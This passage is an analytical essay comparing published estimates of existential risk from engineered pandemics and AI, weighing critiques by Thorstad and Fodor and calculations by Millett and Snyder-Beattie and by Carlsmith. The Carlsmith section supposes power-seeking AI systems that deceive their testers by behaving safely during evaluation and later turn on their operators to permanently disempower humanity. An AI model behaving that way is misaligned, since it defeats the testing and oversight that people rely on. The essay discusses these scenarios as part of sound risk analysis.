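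Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he does not claim AI is an extinction risk. He thinks a badly misaligned system might well keep people alive, because they may be the most interesting thing within its reach, but they would have permanently lost control of their future. His 1 in 10 estimate for AI therefore includes an unknown share of outcomes in which people survive. If that share is two-thirds, the chance of extinction from AI is 1 in 30. His pandemic estimate also includes some chance of permanent collapse, but he does not say how much, so his estimates can't be used to tell which risk is more likely to cause extinction.

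Another of his remarks weakens the ranking further. He said that somebody who put the AI risk at 2% would not really be disagreeing with him, because in an area this uncertain it takes little evidence to shift an estimate by a factor of five. But 2% is below his 3.3% for engineered pandemics. He also mentioned, as a reasonable starting point, a chance between 5% and 95% that humans stop making the decisions once a smarter system exists. Multiplied by his 50%, that range gives 2.5% to 47.5%. The lower end is below the pandemic figure, but most of the range is well above it.

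The book leaves some doubt about which AI disasters its 1 in 10 estimate covers. Aird distinguishes five kinds of AI system: those that do not try to follow their operators' wishes, those that try but make a catastrophic mistake, those that faithfully serve a malicious operator, those that pursue values humanity mistakenly thinks it holds, and those that destabilise something else, such as nuclear strategy. Ord writes mostly about the first kind. He also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual shift to a future run by machines, but does not make clear whether the estimate includes them. If it does not, the table understates the total risk from AI. The table's pandemic row covers both accidents and malice.

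Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, noticed that Ord's estimates rise as the danger becomes less familiar, and Ord agreed that there is a strong connection. A long record without disaster can show that a risk is low. AI has no such record, so his estimate averages over a wide range of possibilities, some of them very bad. He added that these large, uncertain estimates could change the most with a little new evidence. His estimate is therefore higher for AI than for pandemics partly because so little was known about AI in 2020, which is a legitimate reason for a higher probability but also a reason to expect the difference to change.

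### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of posts that effective altruists exaggerate existential risks. Effective altruism, a movement Ord helped to found, tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Thorstad reports that its leading members put the existential risk from biology at between 1.0% and 3.3%, so Ord's figure of 1 in 30 is at the top of their range. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) looks in Ord's chapter on biology for an argument that reaches this figure and does not find one.

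Ord's evidence on laboratories consists of gain-of-function experiments and a list of escapes. He concludes that even the highest level of laboratory security is not enough for pathogens that could start a pandemic on the scale of 1918 or worse. Thorstad replies that nobody regards another 1918 as an existential catastrophe. He cites a thousand-page study of gain-of-function research, commissioned by the US government in 2014, that did not discuss existential risk and whose largest modelled death toll was 80 million, about 1% of humanity. Ord had said that little of the existential risk comes from this research, so the laboratory evidence supports little of his 1 in 30 estimate.

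Ord describes the Soviet biological weapons programme, which at its height employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories and reportedly stockpiled over 20 tons of smallpox. Thorstad complains that Ord leaves out the programme's poor results. He quotes a specialist who concluded that in twenty years the Soviet scientists never produced a biological weapon that would have changed the outcome of a war, or even of a battle. Ord also suggests that states might build a pathogen able to threaten all of humanity as a deterrent. Thorstad objects that Ord gives this idea a single sentence, when states already have nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

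Thorstad accepts that rare events may dominate the average death toll from biological attacks, as Ord says, but adds that the published estimate of this kind most favourable to Ord is orders of magnitude below 1 in 30.

The spread of biotechnology matters most to Ord's case. He describes the growing number of people able to use it, turns to Aum Shinrikyo, and then asks two questions about what happens when such a group gains the ability to start a global pandemic. Thorstad objects that these questions are not arguments. He cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who studied the risks of synthetic biology and expect a terrorist attack to use an imperfect strain and crude methods, and to kill far fewer people than the usual scenarios assume.

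Ord and Thorstad also disagree about what Aum wanted. Ord writes that the cult "sought to bring about the destruction of humanity". Thorstad says the research record clearly shows this is false. ÓhÉigeartaigh's account is close to Ord's. He says the cult hoped to kill everyone except its own members. If Thorstad is right, Ord loses his best example of a capable group with the motive, and q in the formula above should be smaller, but a single group could never have given a precise estimate of q. The cult's failure with anthrax seems more informative. It had several thousand members, some of them trained in chemistry and biology, and although its nerve-agent attacks killed 22 people by Ord's count, it never managed to make anthrax into a weapon.

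Thorstad's post argued against Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics by saying that nobody expects 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to produce one existential catastrophe. A commenter correctly replied that Ord was estimating the risk from natural pandemics in general, some of which could be far deadlier than COVID-19. Another reply was that Ord's claim covers the whole century, and amateur biology may be much more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023. Experts who find little evidence of danger today are therefore answering a different question, and there can be no direct evidence about 2085 yet.

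The second reply does show that present-day scepticism cannot refute Ord, but it does not support 1 in 30 in particular, because the same defence would work for 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 3. Thorstad has shown that the chapter does not justify the number, and Ord more or less conceded this when he told readers that the chapters need not compel them to accept it. Showing that the number is too high requires a separate argument. Thorstad bases his on earlier posts in his series, which gave about a dozen reasons why many specialists in biosecurity and public health doubt that the risk is high. He concludes that Ord needs especially detailed and strong arguments to overcome those doubts.

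Ord does not accept that burden of proof, at least for AI. In the interview he asked why anyone should start with a tiny probability that humans will lose control to something smarter and make others prove that it is higher. Thorstad's approach is more persuasive for disease, because humanity has a long record of surviving pandemics. Ord's is more persuasive for machines smarter than people, because there is no such record for them. If so, a reader who takes both of them seriously should probably cut the pandemic figure by more than the AI figure.

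Thorstad also writes that Ord's estimates run to 2100, but they cover a hundred years, to about 2120. At a constant annual risk, 1 in 30 over a hundred years becomes about 2.7%, or 1 in 37, over eighty. The risk by 2100 would be lower still if the danger grows with the technology, as Ord expects, because a disproportionate share of it would then fall in the last two decades. Thorstad's criticism still applies, but his dating makes Ord's estimate sound slightly bolder than it is.

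### Fodor's five steps

Fodor tries to supply the calculation that Ord left out. He names five things that must all happen for an engineered pandemic to cause human extinction, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Fodor's probability |
|---|---|
| A pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible | 1% |
| Making it becomes technically feasible within a century | 10% |
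| Somebody makes it and releases it | 20% |
| Public health measures fail in all major countries | 10% |
| Medicine fails to produce a remedy in time | 10% |

The product is 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000. This is more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's figure. Fodor asks readers not to take his numbers very seriously and offers them mainly to show how much he disagrees with Ord.

His reasons for the low values are mostly sensible. A population of about 7,000 might be enough for humanity to recover, so a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people, and no known disease comes close. Hardly any group has wanted to kill indiscriminately. He rejects Ord's suggestion that states might build such a pathogen as a deterrent. A government can prove it has nuclear weapons by testing one, but it could not prove it had a secret pathogen without helping its enemies prepare for it. He also thinks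 Ord neglects that as more people learn biotechnology, more of them will use it to detect and cure disease.

The 1% for the first step lowers the result most and is the hardest to defend. One reader with a background in biosecurity replied that the limits on what evolution has produced are not physical limits. Another added that evolution does not select for killing off hosts, and may select against germs that kill too readily. The absence of such a pathogen in nature is therefore weak evidence that nobody could ever design one. The first reader agreed that causing extinction with a pandemic would be extremely hard now, but expected people's ability to do so to improve drastically over a hundred years. The same reader disputed Fodor's claim that few would want such a weapon, pointing out that the Soviet Union had built weapons meant to spread widely among civilians, whether or not this made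 strategic sense.

Fodor treats the steps as roughly independent, but they probably aren't. A pathogen bad enough to pass the first step is by definition very hard to contain or cure, so public health and medicine should each have well over a 10% chance of failing against it. Raising both chances to 50%, and the first step to 10%, brings the product to 1 in 2,000. Setting all five steps to 50% gives 1 in 32, almost exactly Ord's number. This match is not evidence for Ord's estimate, because someone who knew nothing could also assign 50% to every step, and would get 1 in 1,024 by splitting the same scenario into ten steps. A chain of guesses therefore deserves little more trust than a single guess, although it is much easier to criticise.

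Fodor's and Ord's estimates differ partly because Fodor calculated the chance of extinction, while Ord's 1 in 30 also includes a collapse with no recovery. How much this explains depends on the chance of recovery, which Ord told Wiblin and colleagues some people put at 99.9% and others at 10%. If the chance that an engineered pandemic destroys civilisation everywhere is 3%, a 10% chance of recovery means permanent collapse alone would contribute 2.7%, close to Ord's whole figure. That contribution falls to 0.003% if the chance of recovery is 99.9%. Ord seems fairly hopeful about recovery, since civilisation has arisen independently more than five times and the Black Death killed about a third of Europe without ending civilisation there. Including permanent collapse is therefore unlikely to explain much of such a large difference.

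#### The same method for AI

Fodor applies the same method to AI. He gives a 50% chance that within a century people will develop AI able to outperform humans at essentially everything. He then gives a 10% chance to each of three further steps, which are that the AI gains the power to dominate humanity, that it has a reason to do so, and that it either kills everyone or keeps control permanently. Multiplying these gives 1 in 2,000, about 200 times lower than Ord's figure.

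Fodor doubts that AI researchers can forecast AI, but his first factor equals Ord's. They disagree only about what happens afterwards, where Ord's estimate is 20% and Fodor's is 0.1%. Fodor denies that intelligence brings power by itself. He says Hitler and Stalin took over existing governments through oratory, scheming and the loyalty of their followers, a loyalty that a machine without a body might have difficulty inspiring. He suspects that Ord assumes a system designed to pursue the highest possible reward, when a different design might aim only for results that are good enough. He also sees no reason why a ruling machine's goals should stay fixed for ever.

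The first of these objections is much weaker than it was in 2020, because many people now talk to AI systems every day and some become attached to them. The point about permanence is more interesting because it applies only to futures in which people survive. If an AI system had subjugated humanity, a change in its motives might free people, though one reader who replied to Fodor put the chance of that below 1%.

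The same reader offered their own two chains of probabilities. In the first, a single AI system gains a decisive advantage over everybody, and 80%, 5%, 30% and 99% multiply to about 1%. In the second, many AI systems take power by acting together, and 80%, 10% and 99% multiply to about 8%. Dividing the story into different steps thus moved one person's estimate from a tenth of Ord's figure to most of it.

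Fodor argues that both of Ord's largest risks are exaggerated, but he cuts the pandemic figure much further. AI is three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause the catastrophe in Ord's table, and 250 times as likely in Fodor's essay. Fodor's two figures are not quite comparable, because his AI estimate counts permanent domination while his pandemic estimate counts only extinction. Even so, someone who fully accepted his scepticism would have a stronger reason than Ord's readers to put AI first.

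### Ord's second look in 2024

Ord said in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, that his probabilities were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and that none of them had "moved that far". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear overall direction. Because the rounding is so coarse, either risk could have risen or fallen by half without changing the published number.

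On pandemics, Ord had lost some of his confidence in the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He had expected COVID-19 to set off at least a brief panic of spending on defence against future pandemics, but British spending was disappointing and American spending worse. However, scientists had several vaccines ready within a year, when experts had expected at least two. This supports Fodor's confidence in medicine, at least against a disease as mild as COVID-19. Ord was also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which can reveal a new disease before anyone knows to look for it. Both would work against natural and engineered germs.

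He sounded more worried about gain-of-function research than he had in 2020. In the talk he said it was one of the sources of extreme pandemics that had worried him most when he wrote the book, but he had told Wiblin and colleagues that not much of the risk came from it. The possibility that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory may have affected his memory. He may also have been talking about two different risks, since a leak could cause an extreme pandemic without threatening humanity's future. He added that language models were speeding up the spread of biological know-how, so his case for 1 in 30 depends partly on progress in AI.

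The leading AI systems of 2019 were game-playing agents that learned to beat an opponent and had no information about human values. By 2024 they were language models trained on about a trillion words of human writing. Ord thought this removed the problem of teaching a machine what people value, but left the problem of making it care about those values. He was somewhat reassured that language models are not agents by nature, but noted that people would probably turn them into agents. AI companies have since done so on a large scale. Ord considered the race between the largest technology companies bad news and the new interest from governments good news.

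### Estimates by Rees and by Pamlin and Armstrong

Few other authors have given figures for both engineered pandemics and AI. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. His estimate concerns a milder outcome than Ord's, and it covers all dangers together, so it cannot be used to rank pandemics against AI.

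In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) put the probability of an "infinite impact" within 100 years at 0.01% for synthetic biology and between 0 and 10% for AI. An infinite impact is the end of all human life or a collapse into great suffering with no recovery. Synthetic biology is the design of new biological devices and systems, and they thought its worst effects would come from an engineered pathogen that attacked humans or a crucial part of the ecosystem. They listed ordinary pandemics separately.

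They also estimated the chance of an event big enough to start a chain that could end in infinite impact. Their estimate for synthetic biology was 1%, which implies that about one such event in a hundred would end in infinite impact. For AI they gave the same range, 0 to 10%, which fits their view that an extremely intelligent AI is more likely to cause extinction than to do lesser harm. The Oxford participants' answers had the same pattern.

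The AI range runs from zero to a thousand times the figure for synthetic biology, so the two estimates can't be used to rank the risks. Pamlin and Armstrong called their numbers placeholders, to be replaced later with estimates from better methods such as structured expert judgement and simulation.

These two estimates are still a useful check on Ord's. Ord contributed to the work behind them, as did Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, and the Future of Humanity Institute hosted one of the workshops. For AI, the top of the earlier range matches the number Ord published five years later. For engineered pathogens, Ord's number is more than 300 times the earlier one, although the two cover similar outcomes and the people who made them had talked to one another. Such a large disagreement within a small group suggests that the 1 in 30 depends more on who made the estimate than on any evidence the group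 shared.

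## Estimates calculated from records and from chains of argument

One advantage of a calculated probability over a poll or an author's best guess is that critics can change a published input and see how the result changes. For engineered pathogens, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, made three such calculations, based on laboratory accidents, terrorism and war. They needed a probability to compare the value of preventing human extinction with that of ordinary biosecurity work. They also used the 2% from the 2008 Oxford poll, but thought the answers behind it were probably subjective and unreliable. They described all their estimates as initial guesses or rough orders of magnitude.

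### Laboratory accidents

The laboratory model starts with the yearly chance that an accident in American research on potential pandemic pathogens causes a global pandemic, then multiplies it by three factors in turn.

| Step | Value | Result so far, per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident in US research causes a pandemic | 0.002% to 0.1% | 0.002% to 0.1% | Gryphon Scientific's risk assessment |
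| Add deliberate misuse | × 2 | 0.004% to 0.2% | Gryphon's view that misuse is about as serious as accidents |
| Add research in other countries | × 4 | 0.016% to 0.8% | Assumption that a quarter of the research is American |
| The pandemic ends in existential catastrophe | × 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^-8 to 8 × 10^-7 | Guess |

Over a century, the result is between 1 in 625,000 and 1 in 12,500. Only the estimate in the first row relies much on records, and it relies on them less than it seems to.

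Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland, produced the thousand-page study that Thorstad used against Ord. The US government had paused its funding of gain-of-function research in October 2014, and the National Institutes of Health then gave Gryphon a $1.1 million contract to assess the risks and benefits, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon's principal investigator, Casagrande (2016), explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that the study estimated how much more dangerous it is to work on modified viruses than on natural ones. This comparison doesn't require the actual accident rate, because the rate cancels out if workers make mistakes equally often with both kinds of virus.

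Millett and Snyder-Beattie needed the actual rate. Gryphon's client had wanted it too, but Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) wrote in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that missing data had forced them to measure relative risk instead. They had found that human error was the main source of danger and that hardly anyone had measured it in biological laboratories. They could find only a study of bite injuries among veterinary technicians in Minnesota, so they borrowed error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive system for recording accidents in high-containment laboratories, and apparently nobody knew how many of these laboratories were operating.

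Gryphon's draft did include a short section on absolute risk. Lynn Klotz, a biochemist who works on arms control, quotes that section and reconstructs the arithmetic in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015). Gryphon knew of no infections among workers at about 100 laboratories over 20 years, or 2,000 laboratory-years, but supposed that three had gone unreported, a rate of 0.15% per laboratory-year. In Gryphon's model, about 2% of infections start a local outbreak and about 20% of local outbreaks become a pandemic, so 0.4% of infections lead to a pandemic. With 0.15 infections a year across the 100 laboratories, there would be one pandemic roughly every 1,700 years. Gryphon gave a range of 750 to 5,000 years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 0.002% to 0.1% means one pandemic every 1,000 to 50,000 years, which overlaps with Gryphon's range but extends to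 much lower probabilities.

The figure of three infections is a guess, and the estimated pandemic rate is proportional to it. If the record is complete, three is a pessimistic guess, because at a rate of 0.15% per laboratory-year, the chance of no infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.9985^2000, or about 5%. Klotz doubts that the record is complete and thinks there were probably more than three infections. Many influenza infections are too mild to notice, a researcher who falls ill will usually assume that the virus came from outside the laboratory, and reporting a doubtful case makes work for everybody. The record can't settle the question, because it would list no infections whether none occurred or none were reported.

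In 2012, Klotz estimated a 50% chance that a pathogen would escape within five and a half years from one of the laboratories working on the most worrying viruses. Undark, a science magazine, reports that he now considers this result out of date. Gryphon's three infections in 20 years imply a chance of about 56% over the same period, although for a different set of laboratories. On either estimate, a laboratory infection is likely before long, but how often such an infection becomes a pandemic matters much more.

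Klotz thinks Gryphon's 0.4% could be 50 times too low, because one infected researcher can start a pandemic without a separate local outbreak first. Applying his correction to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's worldwide range gives a pandemic caused by research about every two and a half years at the top of the range and every 125 years at the bottom. The higher rate is hard to reconcile with recent history, but nobody could rule out the lower one. So even the first and best-supported part of the model is uncertain by a large factor.

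The doubling for misuse also rests on little evidence. Casagrande pointed out that laboratories monitor and isolate workers after a known accident, whereas a person who secretly infected a member of the public would give no warning. Such an infection would therefore be much more likely to start an outbreak, and one every 50 to 200 years would create as much risk as all accidents combined. Judging by how often relevant incidents had occurred, he advised the government to give security as much consideration as safety. Millett and Snyder-Beattie turned this advice into a factor of exactly two, which is a sensible reading, but the advice was about how much attention security deserves and did not measure how often misuse will happen.

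#### From pandemic to extinction

The last row matters most. Gryphon's analysis put the deaths from an escaped natural influenza virus at between 4 million and 80 million, and other scientists have suggested up to a billion for some modified viruses. A billion deaths would be the worst disaster in history, but seven out of eight people would survive. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that 1 pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, either extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. They called this figure "somewhat arbitrary" and "excessively conservative", meaning that they expected the true share to be higher.

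If the share of pandemics that end in catastrophe is 1 in 100, the model's result over a century rises to between 0.016% and 0.8%, while a share of 1 in a million lowers it to between 1 in 62.5 million and 1 in 1.25 million. Gryphon's accident analysis provides no basis for choosing between these values. At the top of the pandemic range, about 1 pandemic in 40 would have to end in catastrophe to match the Oxford participants' 2%. At the bottom, the result would be only 1.6% even if every such pandemic killed everybody.

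History provides a little evidence about this step. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention the Western Abenaki, a Native American people who lost 98% of their population after European diseases arrived. Losses on that scale tended to occur when several new diseases struck people with no immunity to any of them. A 98% loss today would leave 160 million survivors, so the case suggests that it is possible to kill nearly everyone but considerably harder to kill everyone. It is weaker evidence about whether the survivors could rebuild.

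According to Klotz, the 100 laboratories in Gryphon's figure mostly studied seasonal influenza. If so, many of the accidents behind the figure would involve fairly ordinary viruses, and their frequency is weak evidence about the risk from a pathogen that somebody designed to kill as many people as possible. Klotz applied Gryphon's numbers separately to modified bird flu. For ten laboratories working for ten years with strict precautions, he calculated a pandemic probability of 0.0018%. He assumed that such a pandemic would kill 90 million people, which gives an average of about 16 deaths per laboratory per year, and argued that no ethics board would approve an experiment on those terms. His argument for banning the work is much easier to defend than the estimate in the last row of the table because it doesn't depend on any probability of extinction.

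### Terrorism and war

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's other two calculations use records of deaths in attacks and wars. Earlier researchers had found that these deaths follow a power law, in which each tenfold rise in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. In the simplest version, the share of events that kill more than x people is

x^(−a)

where the exponent a comes from fitting the formula to past events. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons a is about 0.5, so an attack becomes about three times rarer with each tenfold rise in deaths. About 1 attack in 30 would kill more than 1,000 people, and about 1 in 71,000 would kill more than 5 billion.

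| Input | Terrorism | War | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 1 | 0.5 | Records |
| Exponent | 0.5 | 0.41 | Fitted to records |
| Share that kill more than 5 billion | 0.000014 | 0.0001 | Extrapolation |
| Share of those due to biological weapons | All | 10% | Guess for war |
| Share of those that end in extinction | 10% | 10% | Guess |
| Annual probability | 1.4 × 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-7 | Product |

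The records behind the first two rows are real, if sparse. The war data cover 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. For biological terrorism, Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, roughly one a year. The problem is that the deadliest of those incidents, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people, and the formula extrapolates from there to an attack a billion times larger.

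When extrapolating this far, small errors in the exponent have large effects. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the terrorism estimate about nine times smaller, and lowering it to 0.4 makes it about nine times larger. A single exponent also may not hold across the whole range. A bomb or a letter containing anthrax kills the people it reaches, while a contagious disease spreads by itself until something stops it. Nearly all recorded attacks were not contagious, so we can't infer from them how large a contagious attack might become.

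The formula also assumes that the smallest possible event kills one person. However, the rate of one attack a year includes hoaxes, threats and failures, and only one of the 42 incidents killed anybody. If fatal attacks happen about once in 40 years, the terrorism estimate should be about 40 times lower, at roughly 3 in 100 million a year. The same assumption may make the war estimate too low, because lists of wars often leave out conflicts with fewer than 1,000 deaths. If all 97 wars killed at least 1,000 people, the formula should start at 1,000 deaths instead of one, which would make the war estimate 17 times higher, or nearly 0.1% over a century.

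The power law also can't hold for the largest attacks, because no attack can kill more people than there are. Taken literally, it implies that 79% of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people would also kill more than 8 billion, which is everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie sensibly replaced the last part of the curve with their own guess that 10% of such attacks would lead to extinction. As in the laboratory model, the step from disaster to extinction is a guess, even though most of the arithmetic before it looks statistical.

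The power law better supports a more modest conclusion, that when the exponent is this small, most of the expected deaths come from a few very large events. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 account for the vast majority of American deaths from terrorism, and that wars between great powers account for most deaths in war. A government that plans only for the typical attack will therefore miss most of the danger, even at scales well below extinction, where records still exist.

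### The distance from the poll

The table multiplies each annual probability by 100 and compares the result with the Oxford participants' 2%.

| Calculation | Probability over a century | As odds | How many times larger the 2% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory model, low end | 0.00016% | 1 in 625,000 | 12,500 |
| Laboratory model, high end | 0.008% | 1 in 12,500 | 250 |
| War | 0.005% | 1 in 20,000 | 400 |
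| Terrorism | 0.014% | 1 in 7,100 | 140 |

Ord's 1 in 30 is about 240 times the terrorism estimate, which is the highest of the four. The calculations cover different routes to catastrophe, so adding them is reasonable, although terrorism and the misuse of laboratories overlap somewhat. Even with the high end of the laboratory model, the total is only about 0.027%, roughly 1/75 of the poll's median.

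Millett and Snyder-Beattie accepted that their calculations left out what they considered the main source of future risk. If technology makes it cheap and easy to build advanced biological weapons, the records of the last two centuries will be a poor guide to the next century. They made no allowance for this because it would have rested on qualitative arguments they thought far more contentious than their other inputs. They therefore presented the calculations as conservative, while warning that the true risk could differ by many orders of magnitude.

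This is a good reason to think the real risk is higher than 0.027%, but it doesn't show how much higher. New technology would have to multiply the risk by about 75, averaged over the century, to produce the poll's 2%. If the number of people able to make such a weapon grows by a factor of thousands, as Ord expects, and the risk grows in proportion, the multiplier would easily exceed 75. If defences improve at the same pace, as Fodor expects, it could be close to one.

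Thorstad is harsher, writing that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support even for their low estimates and that extrapolation from power laws faces substantial difficulties. He is right about the steps that lead to extinction, for which they offer almost no evidence. They admitted most of this themselves, and they needed only a rough lower bound. But their calculations don't provide a safe lower bound either, because counting only fatal attacks reduces the terrorism model's estimate by a factor of about 40. Leaving out future technology makes their estimates conservative only if the other inputs aren't too high.

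They also argue that uncertainty about such a low estimate is a reason for more concern, because the true probability could be much further above the estimate than below it. If a reader gives 90% weight to the terrorism model's 0.014% and 10% to the poll's 2%, the combined probability is about 0.21%. That is 15 times the model's figure, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the poll. A careful calculation therefore has little effect on the estimate of anyone who gives even modest weight to a much higher opinion.

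The choice of estimate can determine whether reducing the risk seems worth the money. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme to strengthen health systems for a century, which they assumed would cut the extinction risk by 1%. If all future generations count, the programme costs $1,600 or less per year of life saved, even on the lowest estimate. They then discounted future benefits by 5% a year, so that people alive in the near future count for most of the value. With this discount, the poll's probabilities give a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per year of life, below the $100,000 that rich countries typically consider reasonable. The laboratory model gives $330,000 to $16 million, and the power-law models give $190,000 to $500,000. A government that thinks mainly about its present citizens would therefore find the programme good value only on the poll's figures.

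### Carlsmith's six steps for AI

In 2021 there was no comparable record for AI, so the best-known calculation breaks the catastrophe into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on catastrophic risks, assigned a probability to each of six claims about the years up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier claims were true.

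The claims concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and they model the world accurately enough to predict what they would gain from power over people.

| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
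| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
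| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. He would have raised it by a percentage point or two to include disasters in which AI systems seek power without all six claims being true. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't give new values for the six claims.

That increase can't come from the first two claims alone, because even if both were certain, the other four would multiply to only 9.9%. Carlsmith must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later step or given more weight to disasters outside the chain. Small increases in several probabilities are enough to double the result. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first three and five to each of the next two brings the product to about 10%.

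None of Carlsmith's six numbers is a frequency. He based the first on forecasts of AI progress, some made at Open Philanthropy, and on expert opinion and his own. The second reflects his expectation that people will want systems that can plan, because planning is useful for many of the tasks they want done. He gave a 20% chance that collections of narrow tools would work just as well. Both numbers would probably be higher today, since AI agents are now common and the December 2024 survey estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. Raising them to 90% and 95% and leaving the other four unchanged gives an overall probability of a little over 8%.

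Carlsmith found the third claim much harder to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances. But developers need only a system that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, and he thought this might not be so hard. A dangerous system might deceive its testers by behaving safely during tests. To do so, it would need goals that extend beyond its release, and it would have to escape detection by people looking for this behaviour. However, a company under pressure from competitors might release a system it knew to be risky.

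The fourth and fifth claims are about whether people would notice and respond. Carlsmith expected smaller incidents to serve as warnings before any trillion-dollar failure. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and one estimate of the cost of COVID-19 in the United States is $16 trillion, so a disaster of that first size would be much less severe than humanity losing control. People might respond to failures by recalling the systems, passing laws or agreeing on international bans. Nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in the use of nuclear power, and most countries have stayed away from human cloning for ethical reasons. But AI could improve too quickly for people to learn from its failures, or a system could behave well for years after release and turn on its operators only once it was likely to win.

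Carlsmith assigned 95% to the last claim because he considered a permanent, unintended loss of human power very likely to destroy most of the future's value. His 5% estimate covers more than extinction, for which he gave no separate probability, but it excludes harm from people misusing AI that does what they want.

#### Can a chain give the right answer?

Carlsmith gives several reasons why multiplying steps can make a risk look too small. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier claims are true. Someone estimating the fourth claim, for example, should picture a world in which power-seeking systems are already much easier to build than safe ones, and in which companies badly want to build them. Someone who pictures today's world instead will probably give too low an answer. The number of steps can also affect the product, as it did with Fodor's chains, because people avoid giving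 very high probabilities. This is part of what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". A catastrophe might also happen even if one of the claims is false, for instance if somebody without a strong incentive builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity.

To test whether a long chain of claims biases the estimate downward, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three claims instead of six. Advanced systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones (35%), and the dangerous ones permanently disempower humanity (20%). The product is 4.6%, slightly lower than with six claims, whereas the bias should have made the shorter version's result higher. But Carlsmith had already settled on 5% and was trying to be consistent, and he recognised that the check was limited. A better test would give the two versions to different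 people who had not seen his numbers.

The 5% may also be too high. Carlsmith worried that the argument describes a very specific future, and that such detailed predictions are usually wrong in ways nobody has considered. Shortening the argument would not necessarily fix this, since it could hide necessary steps as easily as remove unnecessary ones. Carlsmith also said that he talks about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who are concerned about it, and that he can't fully correct for their influence. Thorstad devoted three posts in his series on exaggerated risks to Carlsmith's report.

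Carlsmith's own uncertainty is probably larger than any of these corrections. He got about 1% when he put low values into the chain and about 40% when he put in high ones. Six steps at 46% each multiply to about 1%, and six at 86% multiply to about 40%. Many people would struggle to say whether 46% or 86% better describes a claim about AI in the 2060s. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

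### Setting the calculations side by side

Carlsmith's 5% is almost 200 times the sum of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest estimates, although it covers less than half as many years. This doesn't mean that AI is 200 times as dangerous as engineered pathogens, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie deliberately left out new technology, which is Carlsmith's entire subject. Uncontrolled AI systems had caused so few deaths by 2021 that extrapolating from them would have been close to meaningless. A fairer comparison needs to use the same method for both risks. Fodor's two chains of argument do this, but they consist of guesses.

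Records can establish how often fairly small events happen. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that biological warfare happens in about one year in ten, based on 18 known or suspected uses of biological weapons between 1915 and 2000 and allowing for the unusual number during the world wars. People can check this estimate against the next few decades. They can also check the laboratory model's rate of pandemics to some extent, since a rate of 0.8% a year gives a more than even chance of one within a century. No one can check the model's 1 in 10,000 chance that such a pandemic ends civilisation, because any civilisation that observes the outcome has survived it. Records are also a poor guide to future risk when its cause is changing.

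A chain of argument can cover dangers that have no historical record. It also shows where two people disagree, which a poll can't do. Someone who gives the fifth of Carlsmith's claims 1% instead of 40% gets a total of about 0.13%, and can then discuss with him whether people would regain control after a very expensive failure, instead of just comparing totals. Researchers can also look for evidence on one claim at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the case similarly, into claims such as whether AI systems will know that they are in training, develop the wrong goals and seek power, and matches these to Carlsmith's. Experiments can provide evidence on all three. They can provide much less evidence on whether humanity would recover, and evidence that one step is likely doesn't make the remaining steps likely.

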